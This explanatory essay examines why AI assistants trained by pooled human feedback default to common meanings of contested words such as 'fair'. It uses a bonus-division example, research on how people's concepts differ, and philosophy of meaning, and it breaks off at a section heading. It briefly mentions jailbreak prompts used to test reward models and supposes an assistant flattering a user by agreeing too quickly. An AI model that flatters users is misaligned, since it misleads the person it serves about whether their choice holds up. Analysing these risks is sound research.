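# Learning What an Individual User Means: Personal Concepts, Common Meanings and AI Assistants

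## Why do assistants default to the common meaning of a word?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next. Developers turn such a model into an assistant partly by asking many people which of two answers is better, then adjusting the model to favour the answers they chose. This works well where people agree. Words such as "fair", "safe" and "professional" are harder because people use them in different senses, and the training merges everyone's judgements into one standard. A user who means something less common by one of these words may get an answer based on other people's meaning. Psychologists have long used structured interviews to find out how an individual draws such distinctions. AI researchers have begun to ask whether assistants could, and should, run those interviews or infer a person's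 usage from examples.

Suppose Ana owns a small firm with three employees and asks an assistant to propose a fair division of a €12,000 bonus pool. Equal shares would give everyone €4,000. If the employees brought in 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the year's sales, shares by sales would be €6,000, €3,600 and €2,400. If the employee with the lowest sales also has the lowest salary and supports two children, a division by need might give that person €6,000 and the others €3,000 each. People call all three divisions fair, but "fair" means equal treatment in the first, reward for contribution in the second, and help for those who need it most in the third.

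Formal theory does not settle which division of the bonus is fair for Ana. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) tested language models against several mathematical definitions of fair division, including equitability (everyone values their own share equally), envy-freeness (nobody would rather have someone else's share) and the maximin rule associated with John Rawls (the worst-off person does as well as possible). Equal shares satisfy equitability and envy-freeness if Ana's employees all value money alike. The maximin rule also favours equal shares if only the bonus is considered, but shifts towards need if salaries and dependants are included. Shares based on sales are not envy-free, because the two employees with smaller shares would rather have the largest one, but someone who thinks reward should follow contribution would still call them fair.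 Hosseini and Khanna also found that the models' divisions did not match people's preferences about distribution, so an assistant's default can differ from the popular view as well as from Ana's.

Ana is the *principal*, the person the assistant acts for, who is usually the user. "Fair" is a *contested word*, one whose correct application people dispute, often because it expresses approval or disapproval. Its *common meaning*, or population-average meaning, is the sense that best fits how a population uses it. Ana's *personal concept* of fairness is the distinction she draws with the word, shown by which cases she applies it to and why. Suppose her concept is close to shares by sales.

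### Facts, preferences and meanings

An assistant might learn facts about Ana's situation, such as that she has three employees and that one of them has two children. It might also learn her preferences, such as that she likes short answers and hates awkward conversations about money. What she means by "fair" is a third kind of information, which is easy to mistake for a preference.

Ana might think that shares based on sales are fair and still choose equal shares this year, because two of her employees have quarrelled and she wants peace. An assistant that took her choice as evidence of what she means by "fair" would misunderstand the word the next time she used it, for example in a pay review.

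Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, showed a version of this mistake in simulation. They built small mazes with passages that some simulated walkers noticed and others took for solid wall. When a walker missed the passages and settled for the goal it could reach, a program that inferred only what walkers wanted was confident, wrongly, that the walker preferred that goal. A program that inferred the walker's goal and its picture of the maze together got the preference right. The researchers gave the same task to 100 people, who also took account of what the walker had noticed. The "concepts" here are beliefs about where one can walk, which are much simpler than the sense of an evaluative word, so the experiment supports the distinction only by analogy. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more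 broadly that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can try to align their values.

### From many comparisons to one score

Developers usually train assistants with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes in three steps. Developers first train a general language model on examples of good answers. They then have it produce pairs of answers to the same request, ask human raters to pick the better answer in each pair, and use those choices to train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

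The merging of judgements happens in the middle step. A standard reward model takes in the request and the answer, and nothing about who did the judging. Two raters who disagree about "fair" therefore supply contradictory labels for identical input, and the fit has to settle on a single number. Most developers relate scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

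Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and only their difference matters. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the observed picks most probable.

Suppose answer A proposes equal shares, answer B proposes shares by sales, and 60 of 100 raters prefer A. The picks are most probable when the formula gives 0.6, which requires e^gap = 0.6/0.4, so the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A system that simply maximises reward will then always give A, even though 40 raters preferred B. Any majority for A has the same effect, and Xiao and colleagues work through an example with a split of 51 per cent to 49. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the developers of many prominent systems reduce each set of picks to a majority vote before fitting, so a 60–40 split enters the training data as a plain win for A and the size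 of the majority is lost.

The assistant may not always give A, because developers normally add a penalty that holds the trained model close to the model they started from. Halpern and colleagues set out the ideal result under this penalty, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(β·r), where a larger β means a stronger push towards reward. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the odds of A over B become 1.5^β. The assistant then gives A 60 per cent of the time at β = 1, about 88 per cent at β = 5 and about 98 per cent at β = 10. If the original model gave A only one time in ten, β = 1 raises that to just 14 per cent. The sense a user gets therefore also depends on the starting model's tendencies, which come from its training text.

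Xiao and colleagues regard the loss of minority answers as a defect, and call the extreme case "preference collapse". They propose a different penalty under which the assistant reproduces the raters' proportions, giving A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. This is sensible if the goal is for a model's answers to reflect the spread of opinion in a population. It does little for Ana, who would get shares by sales four times in ten for reasons unconnected with her. It also suits fewer individual users. If users divide as the raters did, always giving A suits 60 of every 100, while choosing at random in the raters' proportions suits 52 on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). A developer who knows nothing about the person asking therefore does better to choose the majority's answer, and this is probably the strongest practical reason for making the common meaning the default.

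### Why compromise answers win

When there are more than two possible answers, the top-ranked answer might be nobody's favourite. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that pooled training of this kind ranks answers by *Borda count*, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes an idealised reward model that has unlimited data and can give each answer any score.

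Suppose there is a third answer, division by need, and the 100 raters fall into three groups. Forty rank sales first, then equal shares, then need. Thirty-five rank need first, then equal shares, then sales. The remaining 25 rank equal shares first, then sales, then need. Equal shares still beat division by sales, 60 to 40.

| Division | Raters who rank it first | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 25 | (0.60 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.625 |
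| Shares by sales | 40 | (0.40 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.525 |
| Shares by need | 35 | (0.35 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.35 |

Equal shares get the highest reward although the fewest raters would have chosen them. Halpern and colleagues say the rule generally tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over answers that some people love and others reject. Critics of the rule complain that it rewards blandness. Pooled training may therefore teach an assistant a meaning of "fair" that is closer to the one the fewest people object to than to the one most people hold.

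### What the training data leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's judgement but does not reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity or how they read the instructions. Raters who interpret the same instructions differently are in effect labelling for different goals. A contested word in a request would have the same effect. If some raters take "fair" to mean equal and others take it to mean earned, they are answering different questions, but their labels look like disagreement about the same question.

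Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps school students apply to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the poorer minority. But comparisons record only which answer a person prefers, not by how much, so the majority's mild preference wins and the assistant stops mentioning the grant. The researchers proved that no method can reliably recover the average benefit to users from such comparisons alone. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because even with unlimited samples the fit converges on the Borda ranking, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes.

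Halpern and colleagues also explain that if each rater makes only one comparison, the pooled data look the same whether everyone is indifferent between two answers or the population is split into two equal and fiercely opposed camps. A developer could not tell from such data whether "fair" is a vague word or a contested one. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per rater would be enough to distinguish these cases. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result of the whole process as the preferences of a "mythical" representative user.

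Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran an experiment on real data in which "better" had two senses. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in one half of a public dataset and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick an assistant into harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness picks scored the harmful answer higher on 52 per cent of these prompts, and one trained only on the harmlessness picks did so on 4 per cent. A model trained on both halves did so on 25 per cent, which matches neither group's standard. The researchers then trained a variant that predicts a range of scores for each answer. The answers themselves accounted for 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation in scores on the separate halves, but only 0.53 on the mixture. A developer can therefore detect that raters are applying different standards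 without knowing who the raters are, though this would not reveal which standard Ana applies.

Some raters are surely careless, but the 40 who dissented may have had other reasons. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that some raters of online posts highlighted exactly the same words as their evidence and still chose different labels. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces disagreement between raters to several causes besides error, including how long an answer should be, how it should be laid out, personal taste and whether the assistant should have refused. The majority's votes may not all reflect their sense of "fair" either, since some of the 60 who preferred equal shares may have liked answer A because it was shorter. Pooled training scores whole answers, so the assistant learns a sense of "fair" together with whatever else the raters liked. *Personalized Alignment Revisited*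 (Kang, 2026) observes that standard methods treat the disagreement as noise. The evidence for methods that fit a reward to each user is mixed.

### What assistants can retain about a user's wording

Assistants default to the common meaning when a request leaves the sense of a word open. Ana could settle the sense by stating a definition, and the assistants of 2026 can carry one from chat to chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* describes a text field that applies to all of a user's chats and holds 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can also draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps, and users can correct a summary of what it holds. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves topics during a chat, users can read, edit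 or delete them, and by default it stores nothing on politics or religious belief. Many contested words belong to those two subjects. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives as examples a fact, such as not owning a car, and a preference, such as wanting vegetarian recipes. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, lists three forms of preference: instructions, personal tastes or constraints, and implicit preferences such as those that follow from where someone lives. The list doesn't include the sense of a word, though a definition could count as an instruction. The closest example of a remembered meaning is in Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, where a user explains once how the team defines its metrics and later business reviews use those definitions.

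So Ana could write that by a fair bonus she means one based on sales, and her assistant could apply that definition next year too. But she would first have to notice that the assistant was using the word differently, and then be able to explain her own meaning. Her definition might still not cover the employee who spent half the year on parental leave.

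## How much do people differ in what they mean?

Ana will write down what she means by "fair" only if she suspects that her assistant means something else. Studies of everyday words suggest that people often mean different things by the same word without suspecting it. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, looked for such differences in words few people would think to define, including "finch", "seal" and "penguin".

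### Is a penguin more like a chicken or a whale?

Marti and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States and gave each one a target, either an animal or a well-known US politician. The participant then saw 36 pairs from the other nine animals or politicians on the list and chose which of each pair was more similar to the target. Someone with the target "penguin" might choose between a chicken and a whale. Every pair appeared twice, and each time the participant also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

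People repeated their own answer 88 per cent of the time, so few can have been guessing. According to the paper, two people picked at random agreed only about 50 per cent of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret. If a fraction p of people choose one of two options, the chance that two people agree is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. Yet the paper reports agreement as low as 33 per cent for some words, so the researchers must have measured it another way. Their analysis of the patterns in people's answers is more informative than this figure.

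If everyone had the same concept of a penguin and sometimes slipped, the slips would fall more or less at random across the 36 questions, whereas people with different concepts would disagree in a pattern. Someone who thinks of penguins mainly as swimmers might choose the whale over the chicken, the dolphin over the eagle and the seal over the finch. The researchers used a statistical model that groups people with similar answers, adding another group only if that explains the answers much better. The model also allows for slips at the rate people showed when they answered the same question twice, so two members of one group can differ on about four of the 36 questions.

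Using the model on up to 100 people per word, the researchers found between 5 and 13 concepts for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. They then estimated how many concepts their sample had missed, using a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. In its simplest form, the formula squares the number of concepts held by only one person and divides by twice the number held by exactly two. If the researchers find ten concepts, including four held by one person each and two held by two people each, the formula adds 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 unseen concepts, for a total of 14. The paper's estimates ran from about 5 to 50 concepts per word, and its summary gives a figure of at least ten to thirty variants even for common nouns.

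These counts are little help in estimating how often people differ, because most of the concepts could be rare. Suppose a word has ten concepts. If all ten are equally common, two people have a 10 per cent chance of sharing one. If 82 per cent of people hold one of them and 2 per cent hold each of the others, the chance is about 68 per cent. Marti and colleagues estimated this chance at 14 to 70 per cent for animals and 13 to 33 per cent for politicians. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, Celeste Kidd, the study's senior author, gave a figure of around 12 per cent for "penguin", slightly below the paper's range for animals.

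The 12 per cent figure also means that an assistant using the most common concept of a penguin would share it with at most about 35 per cent of its users. If 35 per cent of people hold a concept, pairs who both hold it already make up 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12 per cent, of all pairs. The assistant could still give most users the answer they expected to most questions, because people with different concepts can agree on many of the 36 comparisons.

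In a second experiment, 16 people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and 1,000 others judged whether each adjective applied. People again mostly repeated their own answers (86 per cent), and the model found 6 to 11 concepts per animal and 6 to 16 per politician. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people split on whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues admit that those people may disagree about what "graceful" means rather than about seals. That would make the result more relevant to Ana, since "graceful" expresses approval, as "fair" does.

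Participants were poor judges of how many others agreed with them. On average they guessed that about two thirds did, whether the true figure was 70 per cent or close to zero. Their guesses rose noticeably only for answers that more than about 80 per cent of people shared.

### Beliefs about penguins and uses of the word

People who answer these questions differently may still mean the same thing by "penguin". Kidd told Scientific American that people disagree about whether penguins are heavy, presumably because they have never lifted one. Two people with different beliefs about how heavy penguins are would still point to the same birds at a zoo. Marti and colleagues never asked anyone whether something was a penguin.

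People also differ in what they mean by "similar". In *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, Duan and Lupyan (2023) found that some people give more weight than others to whether two animals belong to the same biological group. These people showed much the same tendency with man-made objects, so part of the variation probably comes from how people compare things in general. Pairs of people with different tendencies did worse in a communication task.

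An earlier study by some of the same researchers bears more directly on what Ana means. In *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019) asked 104 people whether words applied to particular cases. Half judged ten political words, including "fairness", "justice", "equality", "honesty" and "safety", and half judged ten common nouns. One question was whether it is fair to pay none of your workers because you cannot afford to pay them all. Another was whether it is justice or injustice to steal stolen property from a thief. After exclusions, participants gave the same answer to a reworded version of a question 86 per cent of the time. The analysis found about five concepts per word, and participants again overestimated how many people agreed with them.

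Five is fewer than the later study's ten to thirty, but the 2019 study had fewer people and fewer questions per word, so it could distinguish fewer concepts. More surprisingly, "fairness" and "justice" had no more variants than "sun" or "ceiling". The researchers had chosen cases likely to divide people, such as whether the top surface of an upside-down house is a ceiling or a floor. The study therefore indicates roughly how far people can differ over a word when the cases are hard, not how often they differ in ordinary use, where "ceiling" surely causes less trouble than "fairness".

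### Borderline cases

People may also disagree about hard cases without having different concepts. For example, a face halfway between happy and sad will divide people who agree completely about what happiness looks like. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025), Liu, Marjieh and colleagues tried to separate this kind of disagreement from differences in people's concepts.

The researchers used cartoon faces with eight adjustable features, such as the shape of the mouth and eyebrows. In the first experiment, 253 people moved a slider that changed one feature at a time. Some had to make the face as happy as possible, others as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Each adjusted face went to another person, who changed a different feature, and so on for 80 steps. In the second experiment, 684 new people rated how strongly 1,028 faces from the first experiment expressed six emotions.

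People disagreed about clear expressions as well as ambiguous ones. When they rated how happy a face was, their ratings varied more for happy faces than for ambiguous ones. They agreed more when the label was plainly wrong, such as when they rated how sad a happy face looked. Ambiguous faces drew the most disagreement about whether a face was positive or negative overall (an average distance between raters of 0.88, against 0.72 for happy faces and 0.71 for sad ones). Liu and colleagues conclude that people differ in their concepts of emotions as well as in how they handle unclear cases.

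Liu and colleagues' evidence for different concepts is weaker than Marti and colleagues', because raters who disagree about how happy a smiling face is may still all call it happy. Liu and colleagues adjusted for differences in how people used the slider, but they report no repeated ratings of the same face, so we cannot tell how stable each person's view was.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of disagreement may need different remedies, and Ana's bonus pool shows why. Ana may never have considered whether a fair division should use the actual sales of the employee who was on parental leave or scale them up to a full year. Her answer might change from week to week, so an assistant that stored today's answer as part of her concept would be storing a nearly arbitrary choice. The assistant would help her more by pointing out that the case is open and letting her decide. But if she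 firmly believes that rewards should follow sales and applies that view consistently, learning it once could improve many later answers, and asking her about it every time would be tedious.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask the same question twice and see whether the answer changes. The 86 per cent consistency in the 2019 study suggests that many participants had settled views even on hard cases. However, they answered both versions in one session and may have remembered their first answers.

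### Do people differ more over abstract words?

Several studies have found more variation for abstract words than for concrete ones. Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, compared 20 adults on 90 words, using ratings and brain activity, and found larger individual differences for more abstract words. Johns (2024), in *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings*, estimated what words meant to 500 Reddit users from the millions of words each had written. Concreteness explained part of the differences between users, though some of those differences may reflect the subjects people wrote about rather than what they meant by the words. Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, compared the first three words that came to people's minds for 7,619 nouns. People's associations were more alike for concrete nouns, but concreteness accounted for less than 3 per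 cent of the variation between nouns (a correlation of 0.166).

Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Shades of confusion*, asked people to choose a colour for each of 200 words. Most people chose similar colours for "lemon", but their choices for "fairness" varied widely. Each person answered twice, and the more people disagreed about a word, the more individuals tended to change their own answers (a correlation of 0.81). Some of the disagreement about abstract words may therefore come from people who have no fixed colour association. But a person's two answers were still closer to each other than to other people's answers, so some of the differences between people were stable.

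Murthy and colleagues also found that people were good at predicting whether others would share their choice, with a correlation of 0.88 across words. This is compatible with the result from Marti and colleagues, who compared people's guesses with the actual percentages and found that the guesses were too high. A high correlation shows that people know others are more likely to agree with them about "lemon" than about "fairness", but they could know this and still guess too high for both. Ana may know that people argue about fairness in general and still expect her assistant to share her view of this bonus.

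She would probably get something near the average instead. Durstewitz gave the same association task to Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, for 25 sensitive words such as "gender" and "suicide". For 22 of them, the model's answers were closer to a typical person's than people's answers were to one another, as we would expect if the model's answers were near the middle of the human range. The human answers varied about 3.4 times as much as the model's. This was one model and one simple task, but the result fits the account of training in the previous section.

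Ana's own written definition might not correct the default very well. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) asked 125 people to define nine everyday nouns in a sentence. Participants also chose which of two descriptions better matched their understanding of each noun, for example a wild oak or a potted orchid for "plant". A program predicted each choice by picking the description closer in meaning to a definition. It was right 63.0 per cent of the time with the person's own definition and 60.6 per cent with somebody else's, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Most of its success therefore came from what the definitions had in common. The program compared texts crudely, and a current assistant might get more out of a definition. "Plant" is also hardly a contested word. Still, the result is a reason to ask people about cases as well as definitions.

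### Coordination without shared concepts

Experiments on word meaning keep finding only moderate agreement between people, yet most conversations succeed. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, propose that speakers' concepts have to be compatible, so that no conflict arises over what they are discussing, but do not have to be the same. The usual explanation is that people who learn a language in the same community end up with similar concepts, but Kabbach and Herbelot argue that communication may not need this similarity.

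If Ana's three employees had equal sales, equal salaries and no dependants, dividing the bonuses equally, by sales or by need would give each of them €4,000. Ana and her assistant could then agree about fair bonuses for years while meaning different things by "fair". The difference appears only when the employees' sales or needs differ, as they do this year.

Kabbach and Herbelot's own evidence comes from computer models that represent a word's meaning by the words that appear near it in a collection of texts. They built models from different collections and aligned them by choosing which dimensions of each to use. The best choice often included dimensions that did not match each other. This shows that two systems can be aligned without being alike, but the procedure could compare both models directly, and two people in conversation cannot compare their concepts that way.

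Murthy and colleagues had 107 pairs of people play a game in which one player saw a target word and sent a colour, and the other guessed which of four words it stood for. Both players then learned whether the guess was right. Between the first round and the sixth, pairs' success rate rose from 54 to 78 per cent on words with widely varying colour associations, and from 67 to 91 per cent on words with more uniform ones. Players' associations also became more similar. So people can quickly learn to communicate despite their differences, although agreeing on a colour for "fairness" is much easier than agreeing on who deserves a bonus.

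Coordination in the game depended on immediate feedback, but an assistant's user often has less information to work with. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) gives the example of a designer asked to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The designer adds cartoons and bright colours, but the client wanted less text and bolder shapes. Two people would resolve this by discussing what the client meant. A user of an AI system usually sees only the finished poster and has to work out what the system understood differently. Asking for something "less childish" may then change parts that were already right. The paper offers a framework for showing users the system's interpretation so that they can correct it. It aims for enough agreement to complete the task, which is more realistic than identical concepts.

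Hidden differences still matter when the two meanings lead to different actions and the user cannot see this in time. If Ana asks for a bonus proposal, she can read it and object. If she asks the assistant to pick out the "professional" applications for a vacancy, she may never see the ones it rejected. Written documents carry a similar risk because their readers cannot ask what the writer meant. Martí and colleagues note that toxicologists call anything that could cause harm, even water, a "hazard", while most people take the word to mean a likely danger.

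Mistakes about abstract words are also harder to clear up once someone has noticed them. In Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words*, the neuroscientist Kris De Meyer observes that people who disagree about the colour of a penguin can point at one, and that this gets harder as words become more abstract. If Ana points at a proposed division and says it is unfair, her assistant still has to work out whether she objects to the amounts, the use of sales figures, or the treatment of the employee on leave.

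## Whose meaning should an assistant act on?

Even if Ana's assistant works out that by "fair" she means shares based on sales, it still has to choose between her sense of the word and the one most people would use. Philosophers of language have argued for decades about the closely related question of whether a speaker's words mean what the speaker intends or what the community uses them to mean. Both sides have convincing examples, but the examples involve different kinds of words and listeners.

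### The case for the speaker's meaning

People give instructions to get what they want done. If Ana asks for a fair division, meaning one by sales, and the assistant proposes €4,000 each, it has carried out an instruction that another user might have given. Ana is the principal, the money is hers to distribute, and nobody else will read her request.

In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986), Davidson argues more generally for fitting one's interpretation to the speaker. The title comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in a Sheridan play who confuses words that sound alike. She says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets, and her listeners understand her anyway. Davidson explains this with two "theories" that a listener has about a speaker. The *prior theory* is how the listener is prepared to interpret her before she speaks. The *passing theory* is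 how the listener does interpret her on this occasion. A listener who meets Mrs Malaprop expects "epitaphs" to mean epitaphs. Because that makes no sense in the sentence and the word sounds like "epithets", the listener takes her to mean epithets.

The speaker also has both theories. Her prior theory is her guess at how the listener is prepared to interpret her, and her passing theory is the interpretation she wants the listener to reach. Davidson argues that communication succeeds when their passing theories match, even if their prior theories differ, as they usually do.

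A good listener therefore has different prior theories for different speakers, depending on how well the listener knows them. We assume standard meanings when we order coffee or direct a taxi driver because we know little about the other person. So the common meaning is a sensible default for an assistant in its first conversation with Ana. It is much harder to defend after a year of her questions about pay and bonuses, because the assistant would be treating someone it knows as a stranger.

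Davidson also points out that a better way to interpret one remark does not always work better for the next. If Ana jokes that a fair restaurant bill is one that somebody else pays, her assistant needs to understand the joke without assuming that this is what she means by "fair" in later conversations.

Speakers still can't mean whatever they like, because they have to believe that the listener has enough clues to interpret them. Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that by "glory" he means "a nice knockdown argument". Davidson replies that Humpty Dumpty can't mean this, because he knows Alice has no way of understanding him that way. But when the philosopher Keith Donnellan ended a reply to a critic with "There's glory for you", he did mean a knockdown argument, because his readers had the Humpty Dumpty passage in mind. In an earlier essay, Davidson accepts that speakers can even be wrong about what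 their own words mean, since the meaning depends partly on the clues they have given or can justifiably assume the listener has.

On this account, an assistant's memory affects what Ana's words mean, not just how well the assistant guesses. If she asks a new assistant for a fair division, nothing in her request points to sales. She expects the assistant to understand her only because she assumes that most people use "fair" as she does, and Marti and colleagues found that people assume this far too readily. Arguably, her request doesn't mean "by sales", even if that is what she has in mind. The same words could mean "by sales" if she said them to an assistant that had helped her divide two earlier bonus pools that way.

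Mrs Malaprop's listeners notice her slip because the standard reading of her words is absurd. Ana's assistant gets no such warning, because equal shares are a sensible reading of "fair".

### The case for the shared meaning

Hilary Putnam wrote in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His idea of each was just a large deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because he relied on other English speakers who could tell the two trees apart. Putnam called this the *division of linguistic labour*. Most of us use "gold" in the same way, and rely on jewellers and chemists to say which metal is gold. An assistant that learned Putnam's "elm" from the trees he pointed at would learn a concept that included beeches, although he meant only elms.

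Tyler Burge took the argument further in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). He imagined a man who has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, such as that it makes joints stiff and painful. One day the man tells his doctor he thinks it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. As a review of Burge's collection *Foundations of Mind* recounts, the man then gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

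In a passage quoted in an MIT teaching handout, Burge next imagined the same man, with the same body and history, in a community that used the word differently. Doctors there either have not singled out arthritis as a family of diseases or call it something else, and people use "arthritis" for ailments that include the one in the man's thigh. Burge says that in this community the man does not believe he has arthritis in his thigh. His belief involves a concept we lack, and it may well be true. Nothing inside the man differs between the two cases, so Burge concludes that what a person thinks depends partly on how the people around them use words. The man in our community has the ordinary concept of arthritis and is mistaken about it, rather than having a private concept that makes him right.

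This is a problem for anyone who wants an assistant to learn personal concepts. Judging by the cases he applies the word to, the patient's concept of arthritis includes the thigh. An assistant that learned and adopted his usage would agree that he had arthritis in his thigh, and he might never find out what was really wrong. It would have failed him by his own standards, because he wanted to know whether he had the disease doctors call arthritis.

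Burge's conclusion is disputed. McKinsey's *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* argues that the example does not come close to showing what philosophers on either side of the debate have claimed it shows. Other critics think the patient made an ordinary medical mistake, which would show nothing special about concepts. An assistant can serve the patient well without a theory of what his thoughts contain. The patient drops his claim as soon as the doctor corrects him, which is reason enough to use the doctor's meaning.

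### Does the argument carry over from "arthritis" to "fair"?

The patient's case has two features that Ana's may lack. Somebody is in a position to correct him, and he accepts the correction.

It is hard to say who could correct Ana's use of the word "fair". A lawyer could tell her whether her division is legal, a mathematician that shares by sales are not envy-free, and a pollster that 60 people in 100 prefer equal shares, but none of them would have shown that she was misusing the word. She probably wouldn't back down, and might well answer that those 60 people are being unfair to her best salesperson, which would be an ordinary move in an argument about fairness. By contrast, if the patient told his doctor that the medical profession was too strict in ruling out arthritis in the thigh, we would think he had missed the point.

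So Burge's argument does not apply to "fair" as a whole, but it does apply to some other contested words, or to some uses of them. If Ana asks whether it is safe to run a heater off an extension lead, she wants an electrician's answer and will abandon her own view if it differs. If she asks for a safe investment, the answer depends on how much risk she is willing to take, which no expert can tell her. The assistant can test for this difference by imagining that it tells the person how experts or most other people use the word. If the person would say "oh, then I was wrong", the assistant should use the shared meaning. If they would say "then I disagree with them", it has more reason to use their own meaning. The assistant can often predict which answer they would give, and can ask when it can't, though questions take up the user's time.

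Some corrections apply even to "fair". Suppose two employees had the same sales, salary and circumstances, and Ana gave one twice as much for no reason she could name. If she called that fair, most people would doubt that she understood the word or was being sincere. She can also misapply her own concept. Her standard is to reward contribution, so an employee's raw sales figures would be misleading if most of the sales came from a large client that a predecessor had won. An assistant that respects her concept should point this out.

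However, Ana could refuse to accept correction without having a concept of her own. In a later essay, *Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind* (1986), Burge imagined someone who knows that people describe sofas as furniture for sitting on, but suspects that sofas are really works of art. This person is wrong, but is still talking about sofas. Similarly, Ana may be talking about the same fairness as everybody else and disagreeing with them about what it requires. Shares by sales would then be her opinion about fairness, not her meaning of the word.

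While the assistant is drafting her proposal, it doesn't matter whether she has her own meaning of "fair" or an opinion about what is fair in the common sense, since she wants shares based on sales either way. It matters if she asks whether the division really is fair. If she has her own meaning, the answer is yes, but if she has an opinion about fairness in the common sense, she may be mistaken, and the assistant could be flattering her by quickly agreeing.

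### Arguments over how to use a word

W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that for some concepts, such as democracy and social justice, this kind of dispute never ends, and that people can still take part in it reasonably. These concepts express approval of an achievement with several parts, which people can reasonably weigh differently. New circumstances may change what counts as that achievement. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word. All sides also trace their use back to an original example they all admire, which is why Gallie thought they were arguing about one concept and not several.

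"Fair" fits most of this description. Equality, contribution and need are all arguably part of fairness, and Ana gives most of the weight to contribution. It is less clear what shared original example everyone who argues about bonuses looks back to. If Gallie is right, an assistant cannot look up the correct sense of "fair", and it shouldn't treat Ana's sense as a private quirk. It could simply draft the division by sales. If she asked whether the result was fair, it should tell her that hers is one of several reasonable weightings and that her employee with two children could reasonably prefer another.

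Other disputes end once people stop using the word. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers proposed testing for these by barring the disputed term and seeing whether the two sides can still find anything to disagree about. Suppose the employee with the lowest sales tells Ana that her division of the bonus is unfair, and both then have to continue without that word. The employee might say, "I agree that the bonus should go by sales, but I think my salary is too low." Then they never disagreed about the bonus. Or the employee might say, "The bonus should go to whoever needs it most." Then they disagree about what Ana should do with €12,000, and defining "unfair" won't settle that. Chalmers accepts that the test must stop somewhere, since some concepts may be too basic to restate in other terms. "Should" may be one of them.

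An assistant can use the same method on a request. If its draft says "in proportion to last year's sales" where Ana wrote "fair", she can see how it understood her and object if it got her wrong. This requires no interview or stored profile, and it is probably the easiest way to guard against a hidden difference in meaning. It works less well for words like "professional", which people often apply by feel and can't easily replace with a rule.

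David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013) that people who mean different things by a word often still have something real to argue about, though Chalmers's test might suggest otherwise. Such people can disagree about which meaning the word ought to have. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of dispute *metalinguistic negotiation*. For example, two people might agree on every detail of what happens in waterboarding and still argue over whether it is torture. Even if each uses "torture" in a different sense, the argument is worth having, since laws and public condemnation attach to whatever people call torture.

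"Fair" has a similar force in a small firm, because employees find it harder to complain about a division that everyone has agreed to call fair. So if Ana's assistant writes an announcement describing shares based on sales as "the fair division", it is arguing her side of a negotiation with her staff. An employer may ask for that help, just as she may hire a spokesperson. But the assistant should not mistake the announcement for a neutral report, and if an employee later asked it whether the division was fair, Ana's use of the word would be no reason to say yes.

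### When other people rely on the word

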